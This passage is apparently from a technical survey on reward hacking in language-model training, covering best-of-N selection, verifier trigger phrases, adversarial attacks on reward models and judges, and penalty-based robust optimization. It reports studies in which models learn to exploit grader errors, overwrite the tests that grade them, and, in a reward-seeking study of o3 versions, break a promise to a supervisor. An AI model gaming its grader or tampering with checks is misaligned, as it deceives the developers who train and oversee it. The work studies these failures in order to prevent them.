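For one Skywork reward model with 1.7 billion parameters, scoring answers to GSM8K, right answers had a mean score of 4.2 and a variance of 1.9. Wrong answers had a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 5.3. The standard deviations are 1.38 and 2.30, so

n* = exp[3.1² / (2 × 0.92²)] ≈ 280.

For the RAMO reward model, the same calculation gives only about 22. The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. If the Skywork model's means differed by 4 points instead of 3.1, n* would be about 12,000. These statistics also pool many problems, but the theory applies to one problem at a time.

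Scores of wrong answers had a larger variance than scores of correct answers in 16 of the 18 combinations of data set and reward model that Yano and colleagues tabulated. But on GSM8K, nearly all the score distributions had a longer tail towards low scores than towards high ones, so some of the extra variance comes from wrong answers with very low scores. Best-of-N never selects those answers, yet the formula treats the variance they add as if it also made very high scores more likely.

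### How often selection fails on real tasks

Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, precise instructions and Python programming. Each prompt came with 32 responses from one of four language models, and the team knew which were correct. For each of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, they compared how often the four highest-scoring responses were correct with how often all 32 were. A reward model failed if its top four were correct less often.

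Six combinations failed, all of them on MBPP+, the programming task. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. With Starling-RM-7B, accuracy fell from the start and was down 16.5 points by N = 32. Wrong programs near the top of the ranking were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often had valid syntax and a description of the function. These are correlations, so they don't show what the reward models responded to.

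Failure also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus's four highest-scoring responses were correct 13 points more often than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. The error distribution therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy, so test results from one policy may not hold for another.

Pairwise accuracy predicted these failures almost as well as the tail test did, although the theory suggests that it could miss them. The team measured how well each statistic predicted whether a lower N would help on separate prompts, using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC was 0.983 for the tail test and 0.972 for pairwise accuracy, a difference well within the uncertainty. The six failing reward models each ranked between 39%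 and 54% of the program pairs correctly, which is close to guessing or worse.

N = 32 is a small budget, though. Yano and colleagues used 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. In 71% of these pairs, right answers had a higher mean score but wrong answers had a larger variance. If the scores are normally distributed, this implies that accuracy eventually declines as N grows. But average accuracy with the small Skywork model rose from 32.6% at N = 32 to 37.3% at N = 8,192. On the subset of problems where they found reward hacking, accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. Most of that fall came after N = 1,000, so the test with 32 responses could not have detected it.

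In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of verifier errors in a robotics experiment. They had a robot policy propose up to 75 actions at a time and used a physics simulator to choose among them. They then added errors to the simulator, such as normally distributed noise of 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects. Increasing the number of proposed actions from 1 to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% with the accurate simulator and to 47.0% with the flawed versions.

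Some results reverse the average trend. In one group of tasks near human hands, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, though Khattar and colleagues selected this group because it showed the effect clearly. Among the chosen actions that the noisy simulator had predicted to be safe, 95 were unsafe with 5 candidates and 161 were unsafe with 75, because more candidates meant more chances for a wrong prediction.

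### Rare errors and the number of samples

These results connect directly to epsilon-contamination. Suppose a fraction ε of responses receive scores with a different kind of error, whatever that error is. Gui and colleagues compare best-of-N with and without this contamination. The two can differ only if the sample contains at least one contaminated response, so the difference in expected true reward is at most

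range of true rewards × (1 − (1 − ε)^N), which is less than range × Nε.

If ε is one in 100,000, contamination can change the result by at most 0.03% of the range at N = 32, 1% at N = 1,000 and 63% at N = 100,000. Contamination has almost no effect until N approaches 1/ε.

If the contaminated errors have power-law tails and the others are normal, the contaminated ones dominate the highest scores once N is large enough, however small ε is. The average true reward of best-of-N then falls back to the reference policy's average, whereas without contamination it would have approached the best possible reward. With a smaller ε, this still happens, but at a larger N. A rise in true reward up to N = 256 is therefore no evidence that it will still be rising at N = 100,000.

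Best-of-N may never reach a type of error that has a probability of one in 100,000, because few developers would draw that many responses to one prompt. Reinforcement learning reaches such errors more easily because it draws new responses throughout training. A run that scores a million responses will encounter about ten with that type of error, and each can make the next more likely.

### Limiting and adapting the selection

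The simplest remedy is a cap on N. For each combination, Gui and colleagues ran the test of the top four responses on half of the prompts. If the combination failed, they chose the best N up to 32 on that half, and otherwise they kept N = 32. On the other half, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points in the six failing combinations and by 0.85 points across all 65. A softer method, which selects responses at random but favours high-ranking ones, raised accuracy by 9.2 and 0.7 points respectively. Both methods need prompts with known correct answers, as does HedgeTune, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which tunes N or a similar parameter to the point where further selection stops helping.

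Yano and colleagues' method needs no labels. It fits two normal distributions to the scores collected so far and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents right answers. It stops sampling once the number of responses exceeds the estimated n*, provided the distribution with the lower mean has the larger spread. With the small Skywork model and a budget of 8,192 responses, the method used 28% fewer samples, and average accuracy stayed at 37.3%. On the problems with reward hacking, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 7.9%. The method can't help when wrong answers score higher on average, as they did in 11% of cases.

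*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how strongly to select instead of when to stop. It shows that trusting high scores, as best-of-N does, works well when tails are light, while pessimistic selection, which treats very high scores with caution, is better when they are heavy. The method chooses a point between these two strategies by estimating how heavy the tail is with the Hill estimator, a standard statistic computed from the largest values in a sample. In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, it did better than fixed strategies across a range of models.

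The tail of the scores alone isn't enough to tell whether high scores are wrong. A heavy tail may come from a few excellent responses, in which case being cautious means missing them. In the wrong-answer example above, both groups have light tails, yet the top scores are nearly all wrong. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the highest scores, without labels, predicted failures worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.36. They did not test Best-of-Tails itself, because their data lacked the normalized scores it requires.

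### Squashing the scores

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Applying a strictly increasing function to them, such as the logarithm if all scores are positive, does not change which response is selected. This holds even if the function turns a heavy-tailed score into a bounded one.

Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so the size of an error matters even when the ranking stays the same. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the proxy reward as a mix of true acceptability, with weight w, and a spurious component s, with weight 1 − w. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength τ multiplies each response's probability by exp((1 − w)s/τ), in addition to the factor from true acceptability. Doubling all scores squares both factors but does not change which response best-of-N selects.

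*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) limits the effect of extreme scores by subtracting the score of a reference response and passing the difference through the logistic function, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the result is the probability that an annotator would prefer the new response to the reference. The method can average this probability over several reference responses to make it more stable.

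With a reference score of 0, scores of 0, 2, 5 and 600 become 0.5, 0.88, 0.993 and 1. At a τ of 0.05, the optimal policy still raises the odds of a response scoring 2 over one scoring 0 by a factor of about 2,000. But it raises the odds of a response scoring 600 over one scoring 5 by a factor of only 1.14, where the original scores would give a factor of e^11,900. The drawback is that real differences between excellent responses shrink too. The odds of a response scoring 8 over one scoring 5 also rise by a factor of only 1.14.

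Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but warn that it can introduce a different error. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with clipped rewards would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. The bound also has to apply to each response's reward. If a developer bounds a policy's average reward instead, a few enormous scores can still bring that average close to its limit. The policy then gains most by staying near the reference policy, and its true reward barely improves.

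Clipping scores at a fixed cap affects best-of-N because it creates ties. If five of 64 candidates score above the cap, best-of-N with random tie-breaking picks one of the five, much as a quantilizer would. A candidate with an extremely high score is then chosen a fifth of the time instead of always.

A cap also means that a policy gains nothing during training by making an overscored response more extreme, but it still gains by producing such responses more often.

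## Errors that a policy learns to trigger

Under strong contamination, an adversary can corrupt at most a fraction ε of the data. Training doesn't cap the share of responses that the reward model overscores, because the policy can learn to write them more and more often.

Everitt and colleagues showed that no method can do well against an unrestricted opponent. A policy is more restricted, because it can only change how often it writes each response. It can't change how the reward model scores a response, and it isn't trained to lower the true reward. The damage therefore depends on which errors it can learn to trigger.

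### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums perfectly, so the team could add errors of their own to a perfect verifier and still track the true accuracy. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested them on 500 new problems:

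| Verifier used in training | Qwen: answers right | OLMo: answers right |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
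| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as in Rad and colleagues' experiments. Rejecting a common format also only delayed it, because the models soon stopped using that format. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English did not stop the models from learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. But a policy can't avoid every false negative. If a verifier rejects all answers in some subject, the policy gets no signal there and learns nothing about it.

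Accepting near misses led to a plateau. By about step 50, the verifier accepted almost every wrong answer the models gave. All responses in a group then earned the same reward, so their advantages were zero and learning stalled. In the "Certainly" case, the models began with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly, but again nearly every response earned full reward. Qwen could still solve the problems and had only missed the training that makes right answers reliable. Within 16 attempts, it found the right answer to 90.0% of the problems, compared with 91.0% after training without errors.

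With "python", accuracy fell sharply. The models learned to write Python code followed by an invented output with wrong numbers. Qwen solved 86.2% of problems in 16 attempts before any training and 4.0% after this training.

### Why the starting error rate predicts so little

To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues ran about 60 more experiments on OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Two properties of a phrase largely predicted the result: how often the model used it before training, and its conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that responses containing the phrase would receive from a perfect verifier. If every problem has the same accuracy a, and responses with the phrase are right with probability b, it equals

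conditional advantage = (b − a) / √(a(1 − a)).

With an overall accuracy of 20%, a phrase whose responses are right 30% of the time has a conditional advantage of 0.25, and one whose responses are right 10% of the time has −0.25. Egashira and colleagues give four examples. The last column is a rough calculation of the accuracy that would result if training made all accepted responses more common by the same factor, starting from 16% accuracy on every problem:

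| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | Accuracy if all accepted responses grew equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% | 64% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% | 81% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | 59% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | 76% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning, and accuracy leveled off near the value from the rough calculation. The calculation was wrong in opposite directions for the other two phrases. Rewarding "reason step by" led the model to repeat its instructions without answering, while "let me verify" dropped out of use. These phrases probably belong to ways of responding that compete with solving the problem. Responding in such a way and solving the problem both earn full reward, so whichever is more common at the start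 can crowd out the other.

The verifier's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to the errors a policy will learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that passed by accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both. Yet the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate, depending on which side was accepted.

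The same error can also affect policies differently. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so accepting that word had no effect on it. Accepting near misses made this model collapse at nearly every tolerance tested, while the other models plateaued.

A trigger does much less harm when it is less reliable. When "python" worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but accuracy no longer collapsed completely. When it worked half the time, the models didn't exploit it at all. A wrong answer with the trigger then receives an average reward of 0.5, while a right answer always receives 1, so training can favor right answers.

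The results held with a 32-billion-parameter model, two other training algorithms and three random seeds. But they all come from one arithmetic task with artificial errors, and a real verifier may have many triggers at once.

### Leaky tests that training did not exploit

Real errors can behave differently. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 tests per problem and catches many wrong programs that pass the original tests. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 problems with the original tests as the reward, and another copy with the extra tests. Zhang kept everything else the same, ran each version five times, and preregistered the main analysis.

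After 400 steps, the version trained on the leaky tests had earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On new problems, scored with the extra tests, it was only 0.20 points behind, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The model was rewarded for some wrong programs, but it didn't learn to write more of them. These false positives made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last.

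Most of these mistakes already existed before training. On 9 of the 11 problems that Zhang checked, untrained models produced the same wrong outputs at least as often among the programs that passed the leaky tests. Zhang also sampled 16 programs per problem before training and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training. Only about half of the false positives were real bugs, because the extra tests also reject some correct programs.

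The results probably differ from those of the arithmetic experiments because these errors have no common trigger. The word "Certainly" earned a reward on every problem, so a policy that learned to write it benefited on all of them. A program that wrongly passes the three tests for one problem is usually useless for the next. In about 12% of the groups with a passing program, all the passing programs were false positives, so training did reinforce wrong programs. But these updates had little in common, so they could not teach the policy a general way to trigger errors.

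The experiment also gave the model little opportunity to exploit the tests. Both versions improved by less than 3 points on new problems, so they learned little. Zhang repeated the comparison with two other small models, continued for 800 steps, and found no growth in the share of false positives. For one of these models, though, the comparison would probably have missed a rise of four points. Larger models, longer training and more complex programs could give a different result.

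### From verifiers to learned reward models

Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern across the 58 studies they surveyed. Errors that a policy can trigger produce plateaus or collapse, while systematic errors that it can't trigger tend to lower accuracy gradually or stay bounded. For example, one team replaced reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

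The clearest examples of errors that can be triggered come from language models acting as judges. In one study, adversarial inputs led Llama-3-70B to accept worthless responses 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. A policy can find such inputs on its own. When another team trained a policy on competition mathematics with a yes-or-no judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed. Verifiers that only output a score resisted simple attacks better than those that write out a judgment.

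Policies don't find every error. In a study with eight deliberately biased judges, policies exploited six of the biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit biases that had less to do with the task.

The survey excludes most work on reward models trained on human preferences, but the distinction between errors that a policy can and cannot trigger should apply to these models too. Their errors tend to follow patterns, so the errors are more likely to have a common trigger than the gaps in a set of tests. Their scores also usually have no upper limit, so a reward model can score an overrated response above every correct one and keep rewarding more extreme versions of it. A verifier gives an overrated response at most the same reward as a correct one, and learning stops once it accepts every response. With a reward model, the plateaus in the arithmetic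 experiments could turn into declines like the one that Gao and colleagues measured.

Experiments with process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, give some evidence that policies learn to trigger reward errors. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained with such a model as its reward, fell from 71% to 31% accuracy on GSM8K. In another study, rephrasing a policy's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained, which means that much of the gain came from wording. The reward model in that study had resisted gradient-based attacks, so robustness to one kind of adversary may be weak evidence of robustness to a policy in training.

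The survey's evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

### Training an adversary on purpose

Developers can look for a reward model's errors before a policy finds them. Adv-RM, a method by Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trains a policy to write responses that one reward model scores high and another scores low. If R₁ is the score from the target and R₂ the score from the second model, the adversary's reward is

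R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the prompt,

and a much lower value otherwise. The method first rescales both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and λ is between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, a response with scores of 1 and −2 earns 21, while one that both models score at 3 earns −27. The large λ matters because two models can disagree about how good a response is even when both like it. With equal weights, the success rate in one test dropped from 93% to 16%.

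The team attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of the first RewardBench. Human judges then compared each adversarial response with another response that the target had scored lower. An attack succeeded if the judges thought the adversarial response was the worse one:

| Reward model | Adv-RM | Ordinary overoptimization |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
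| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

The last column is for a policy trained on the reward model in the normal way, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Both policies optimize against the same reward model, yet the ordinary one produces far fewer bad responses with high scores. In a simulated version of the experiment, the ordinary policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Ordinary optimization is therefore fairly weak at finding bad responses that the reward model scores highly, because it pushes a policy towards high scores in general, and many high-scoring responses are good. The comparison rests on only about 50 judged pairs per method and reward model, but the gap is large.

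Bukharin and colleagues used the successful attacks as training data. Each new comparison pairs an adversarial response, marked as worse, with an ordinary response that scores above average. They added about 1,000 of these comparisons to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and then attacked that model too. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

Policies trained with the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary one. In the simulated setting, the best true reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that the decline came later and was smaller. Accuracy on the first RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a benchmark would hardly have shown the difference. Adding more than about 1,000 comparisons made the final policy worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses resemble each other.

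Adv-RM takes about three times as much computing as standard RLHF. Its adversary is not trained to write responses that both reward models overrate, so the method has the most trouble finding biases that most reward models share, such as the preference for confident wording that Fein and colleagues found in all five of their models. Attacks on one of the three large models rarely worked on the others, so each reward model needs its own search.

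### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

A wrong score can also leave training unaffected, or even improve it. Shang and colleagues classify errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises. The most familiar harmful error is a score that puts a bad response above the best one. An error is usually harmless if the wrong score is below the policy's average, or if the policy rarely generates the response.

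The helpful errors come from the way that policy gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, divide their attention. If responses share no features, training raises the log-odds of each one roughly in proportion to

probability of the response × (its reward − average reward).

Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82, and the push towards the mediocre response is about 89 times as strong as the push towards the best one. The policy ends up writing little except the mediocre response, which leaves it almost no signal to improve.

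If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy goes straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long when the best response is rare enough at the start. By the same mechanism, a bad response wrongly scored 0.8 can hold up training even though the best response still scores higher.

In an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, each prompt set two requirements for the response. When one was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could lead it to learn both. When the requirements were about equally hard, both schemes tended to work.

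The proofs assume a simplified policy and exact gradients, and a developer can rarely tell in advance which errors will help. Still, the proofs show that the same wrong score can speed up one policy's training and slow another's, depending on what each policy already tends to write. Robust statistics, by contrast, treats any deviation from the clean data as harmful to an estimate.

### Models that learn to please their grader

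The policies discussed so far find reward-model errors by trial and error. A capable language model may also reason about what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior. This is hard to observe because, when the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to please the grader acts the same way as one that tries to do what the developers intend.

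The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards one coding style and users or developers prefer another, and in the other set the preferences are reversed. If both copies adopt the style the grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking. The team first tried the method on models trained to please the grader, the developers or the users. The method identified the right party in most tests, with some failures for the model trained to please users.

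They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. Their behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and smaller or uncertain in the other two.

Another test had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed that tool to finish the task. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

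| Belief instilled by the documents | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and developers want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and developers want the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also found stronger reward-seeking in models that others had trained to cheat on coding tasks. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 points for the original and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

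A model like this is closer to the opponent in strong contamination, who knows how the method works. It could avoid a long search by guessing what the grader overlooks. But the experiments don't show that it would guess correctly, because they measured how models react to beliefs the researchers had given them.

Training on many different tasks may encourage reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them, unlike a trick that works in only one environment. The essay *Physics of RL* explores this with a simple mathematical model, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if the training is diverse enough, even if it is very rare at first.

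### Errors beyond the policy's reach

Without such reasoning, a policy learns to exploit an error only if it sometimes triggers it and training reinforces the result. Shang and colleagues prove a version of this for a reward model that is wrong about only one set of responses. Suppose the size of the errors is at most Δ, training lasts for a time T, and the numbers representing each response have a total length of at most B. Then training on the wrong scores and training on the true ones lead to policies within a total variation distance s of each other, as long as the initial probability of that set is at most

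2s / (Δ × exp(10B²T)).

With Δ = B = T = 1 and s = 1%, this limit is about one in a million. If training lasts twice as long, the limit falls to about one in 24 billion. Rare errors are therefore safe for a while, but the guarantee weakens quickly as training continues.

Experiments also show that whether a policy learns to trigger an error depends on the starting policy, and that a small amount of training data can change this for some policies while barely affecting others. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding task in which the policy could overwrite the tests that graded it. Only two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. When a team first trained six models on examples of which 1.2% contained this kind of cheating, two of them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after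 this training.

### Hardening and trusted labels

Hardening a judge means training it on inputs that have fooled it. In the survey's best-documented case, this lowered the average number of false positives during a GRPO run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But a fresh search found inputs that still fooled the hardened judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Similarly, Adv-RM's attack failed after two rounds, but this doesn't show that other attacks would fail. Hardening removes the errors that the policy would probably have reached first, which may be enough for one training run.

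Repairing the verifier directly works well where errors are concentrated. In Zhang's study, fixing the tests for the 18 worst of 250 problems would remove about half of the false positives. For AI agents that use tools, hardening the grading environment reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate.

Egashira and colleagues tested trusted labels by switching between the faulty verifier and a perfect one during training. Using the perfect one every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. With the "python" trigger, accuracy still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required using the perfect verifier every second step.

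In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every response, so all the learning came from the trusted steps. This might not work as well with a learned reward model. If some triggered responses keep scoring higher than others, the reward model's steps will continue to counteract the trusted ones.

Which problems get trusted labels also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a policy learned from its own majority answers. Providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

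Labels from a stronger language model are not necessarily trustworthy. In another study in the survey, policies trained against judges that reason before answering also learned to fool the stronger judge that the researchers used as ground truth.

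## Optimizing against a set of possible rewards

Developers rarely find every error in a reward model before they train a policy on it, but they can look for a policy that does reasonably well whichever errors remain. Robust optimization starts from an uncertainty set, a collection of reward functions that might be the true one, and picks the policy whose worst result across the set is best. That worst result is not guaranteed as a minimum if the set leaves out the errors the reward model actually makes. If the set allows for many errors that never occur, the policy is too cautious.

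An ordinary penalty on the policy can be equivalent to optimizing against a set of possible rewards, so many developers choose such a set without noticing. Derman and colleagues proved this equivalence for several norms, and it also holds for the KL penalty in standard RLHF.

### The errors behind a KL penalty

Let e(y) be the amount by which the reward model overscores response y, so that the true reward is the proxy reward minus e(y). Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, use convex duality, which rewrites a penalty as the result of an opponent's best choice. For KL divergence this takes only a few lines. Let Z be the average of exp(e/τ) under the reference policy, and let q be the policy that gives each response its reference probability times exp(e/τ)/Z. Taking logarithms and averaging over the trained policy's responses gives

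average e − τ log Z = τ × KL(policy from reference) − τ × KL(policy from q).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is at most τ × KL(policy from reference), which is the usual penalty. If Z is at most 1, log Z is zero or negative, and the average overscore cannot exceed the penalty. Therefore

true reward ≥ proxy reward − τ × KL divergence.

An opponent can always reach this limit by choosing e(y) = τ × log(new probability / reference probability), which makes q equal to the policy and Z equal to 1. So a developer who maximizes the penalized proxy reward also maximizes the lowest true reward possible when Z is at most 1.

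Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often, their scores are 1 and 0, and τ is 0.5. The best policy under the penalty gives A 88% of the time. The worst errors score A 0.28 too high and B 0.72 too low, so both answers have a true reward of 0.72. Brekelmans and colleagues show that, in general, all the responses the best policy gives have the same true reward under the worst errors, so the policy has nothing to gain by changing.

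The condition on Z makes large overscores exponentially rare. If a type of response has probability ε under the reference policy, the reward model can overscore it by at most τ × log(1/ε). At a τ of 0.05, that is 0.69 points for a one-in-a-million type. Heavy-tailed errors break this limit, which is why a KL penalty fails against them. The condition doesn't limit underscores. They can't invalidate the guarantee, because an underscored response is better than its score indicates, but the guarantee doesn't cover good responses that the policy misses.

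### What other penalties assume

A penalty based on chi-squared divergence protects against a different set of errors. This divergence is the average, under the reference policy, of (ratio − 1)², where the ratio is a response's new probability divided by its reference probability. Let C be the average of the squared ratio, which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. The average error under the new policy is the average of ratio × error under the reference policy, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

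average error under the new policy ≤ √C × √(average squared error under the reference policy).

If the average squared error is at most δ², the true reward is therefore at least the proxy reward minus δ√C. The opponent can reach this limit too, by making each error proportional to the ratio. Penalizing C instead of √C gives the same family of policies, with a different penalty strength.

A cap on the probability ratio, as in a quantilizer, corresponds to a limit on the average absolute error under the reference policy. If that error is at most δ and no response becomes more than M times as likely as under the reference policy, the new policy's average error is at most Mδ. The norm balls studied by Derman and colleagues weight every possible response equally, however rare it is under the reference policy.

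The table compares these restraints for δ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05. The last column gives the largest overscore that each set allows for a type of response with a probability of one in 10,000.

| Restraint on the policy | Errors it protects against | Largest overscore |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Average of exp(error/τ) at most 1 | 0.46 |
| Chi-squared penalty | Average squared error at most δ² | 10 |
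| Cap on the probability ratio | Average absolute error at most δ | 1,000 |
| None | Every error at most δ | 0.1 |
| Penalty on the root of the summed squared probabilities | Summed squared errors at most δ² | 0.1 |
| Penalty on the largest single probability | Summed absolute errors at most δ | 0.1 |

In the last two rows, the limit of 0.1 applies to a single response. If the type has many wordings, the limit applies to all of them combined.

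### A length bias and a rare trigger

Two kinds of error from earlier sections illustrate these differences. The first is a length bias of 0.15 points per 100 words, where the reference policy's response lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 words. A policy that writes 300 words more on average has a KL divergence of 4.5 nats from the reference policy, and its responses score 0.45 points too high on average. For τ = 0.05, the penalty and τ log Z are both 0.225, so the KL inequality limits the error to their sum, 0.45. A KL penalty suits a smooth bias like this one very well because the limit equals the actual error.

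The chi-squared inequality is far too pessimistic here. The average squared error is 0.15², but C is e⁹, or about 8,100, which gives a limit of 13.5 points. The limit is this high because the set also contains reward functions that are right about ordinary answers but very wrong about very long ones. A developer who relied on this limit would hardly let the policy change the length of its answers.

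The second error is a trigger phrase that appears in one of 10,000 responses and adds 3 points. It raises τ log Z to 2.54, which weakens the KL guarantee by 2.54 points. If all other responses score 0, the best policy under the KL penalty uses the phrase in almost every response. The average squared error is only 0.0009, which corresponds to a δ of 0.03. With a chi-squared penalty of strength τ/2, the best policy uses the phrase in about 0.6% of its responses.

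The chi-squared penalty is better against triggers because a response's probability grows in proportion to its score rather than exponentially. But a developer must choose the penalty's strength without knowing δ. About 90% of samples of 1,000 responses with trusted scores would not contain the trigger phrase at all, and the measured error would then be too low.

### Coverage and the limits of any method

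Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true reward is attainable when the average squared error is δ². They compare the result with that of some better policy, such as one that gives only excellent answers. C for this better policy is called its coverage coefficient. If excellent answers make up 2% of the reference policy's responses, and the better policy gives only these in the same proportions, each is 50 times as likely under the better policy, so C is 50. A low coefficient means that the reference policy already produces the desired responses fairly often.

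Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below

¼ × δ√C

for every combination of true and learned rewards, however many samples it draws. The reason is the same as for the unavoidable error in estimating a mean. Suppose two types of response each have a probability of 2%, and the reward model scores all responses equally. One of the two types is truly worth 0.71 points more than everything else, but nothing in the scores shows which. The average squared error is 2% × 0.71², or about 0.01, so δ is 0.1. A method can give at most one of the types more than half the time. If the other is the good one, the shortfall is at least 0.35.

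Best-of-N can fall well short of the best possible guarantee. For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues bound its shortfall by a constant times

C × log(1/δ) / N + δ√N.

The left term falls with N, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the better policy's. The right term follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so its own coefficient is at most N and its average error is at most δ√N. The paper also constructs cases where the shortfall grows as √N, up to logarithmic factors, because the selected responses come from rare types that the reward model scores too high.

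Suppose C is 50 and δ is 0.01. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the best N is about 460, where the bound is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.32. At N = 10,000 the right term alone is 1, which is the whole range of rewards. No method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of δ√C, which is about 0.07 here. Even with the best N, the bound on the shortfall of best-of-N shrinks only as δ to the power of 2/3, so an error a thousand times smaller makes the bound a hundred times smaller. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N improves on this rate in the worst case.

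Best-of-N does much better if the largest ratio of the better policy is also small. Its guarantee then has the best possible order up to a logarithmic factor, with the largest ratio in place of C. Sriraman and Block later found best-of-N to be close to optimal, but they measured win rates and ranking errors instead of average rewards and squared errors.

### Pessimistic sampling

In best-of-N, a single number determines both the size of the sample and how extreme the selection is. The method of Huang and colleagues separates the two. It aims for the policy that maximizes

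average proxy reward − (τ/2) × chi-squared divergence.

The solution gives each response its reference probability multiplied by

weight(y) = (proxy reward(y) − λ) / τ, or zero if this is negative,

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method approximates this policy without any training:

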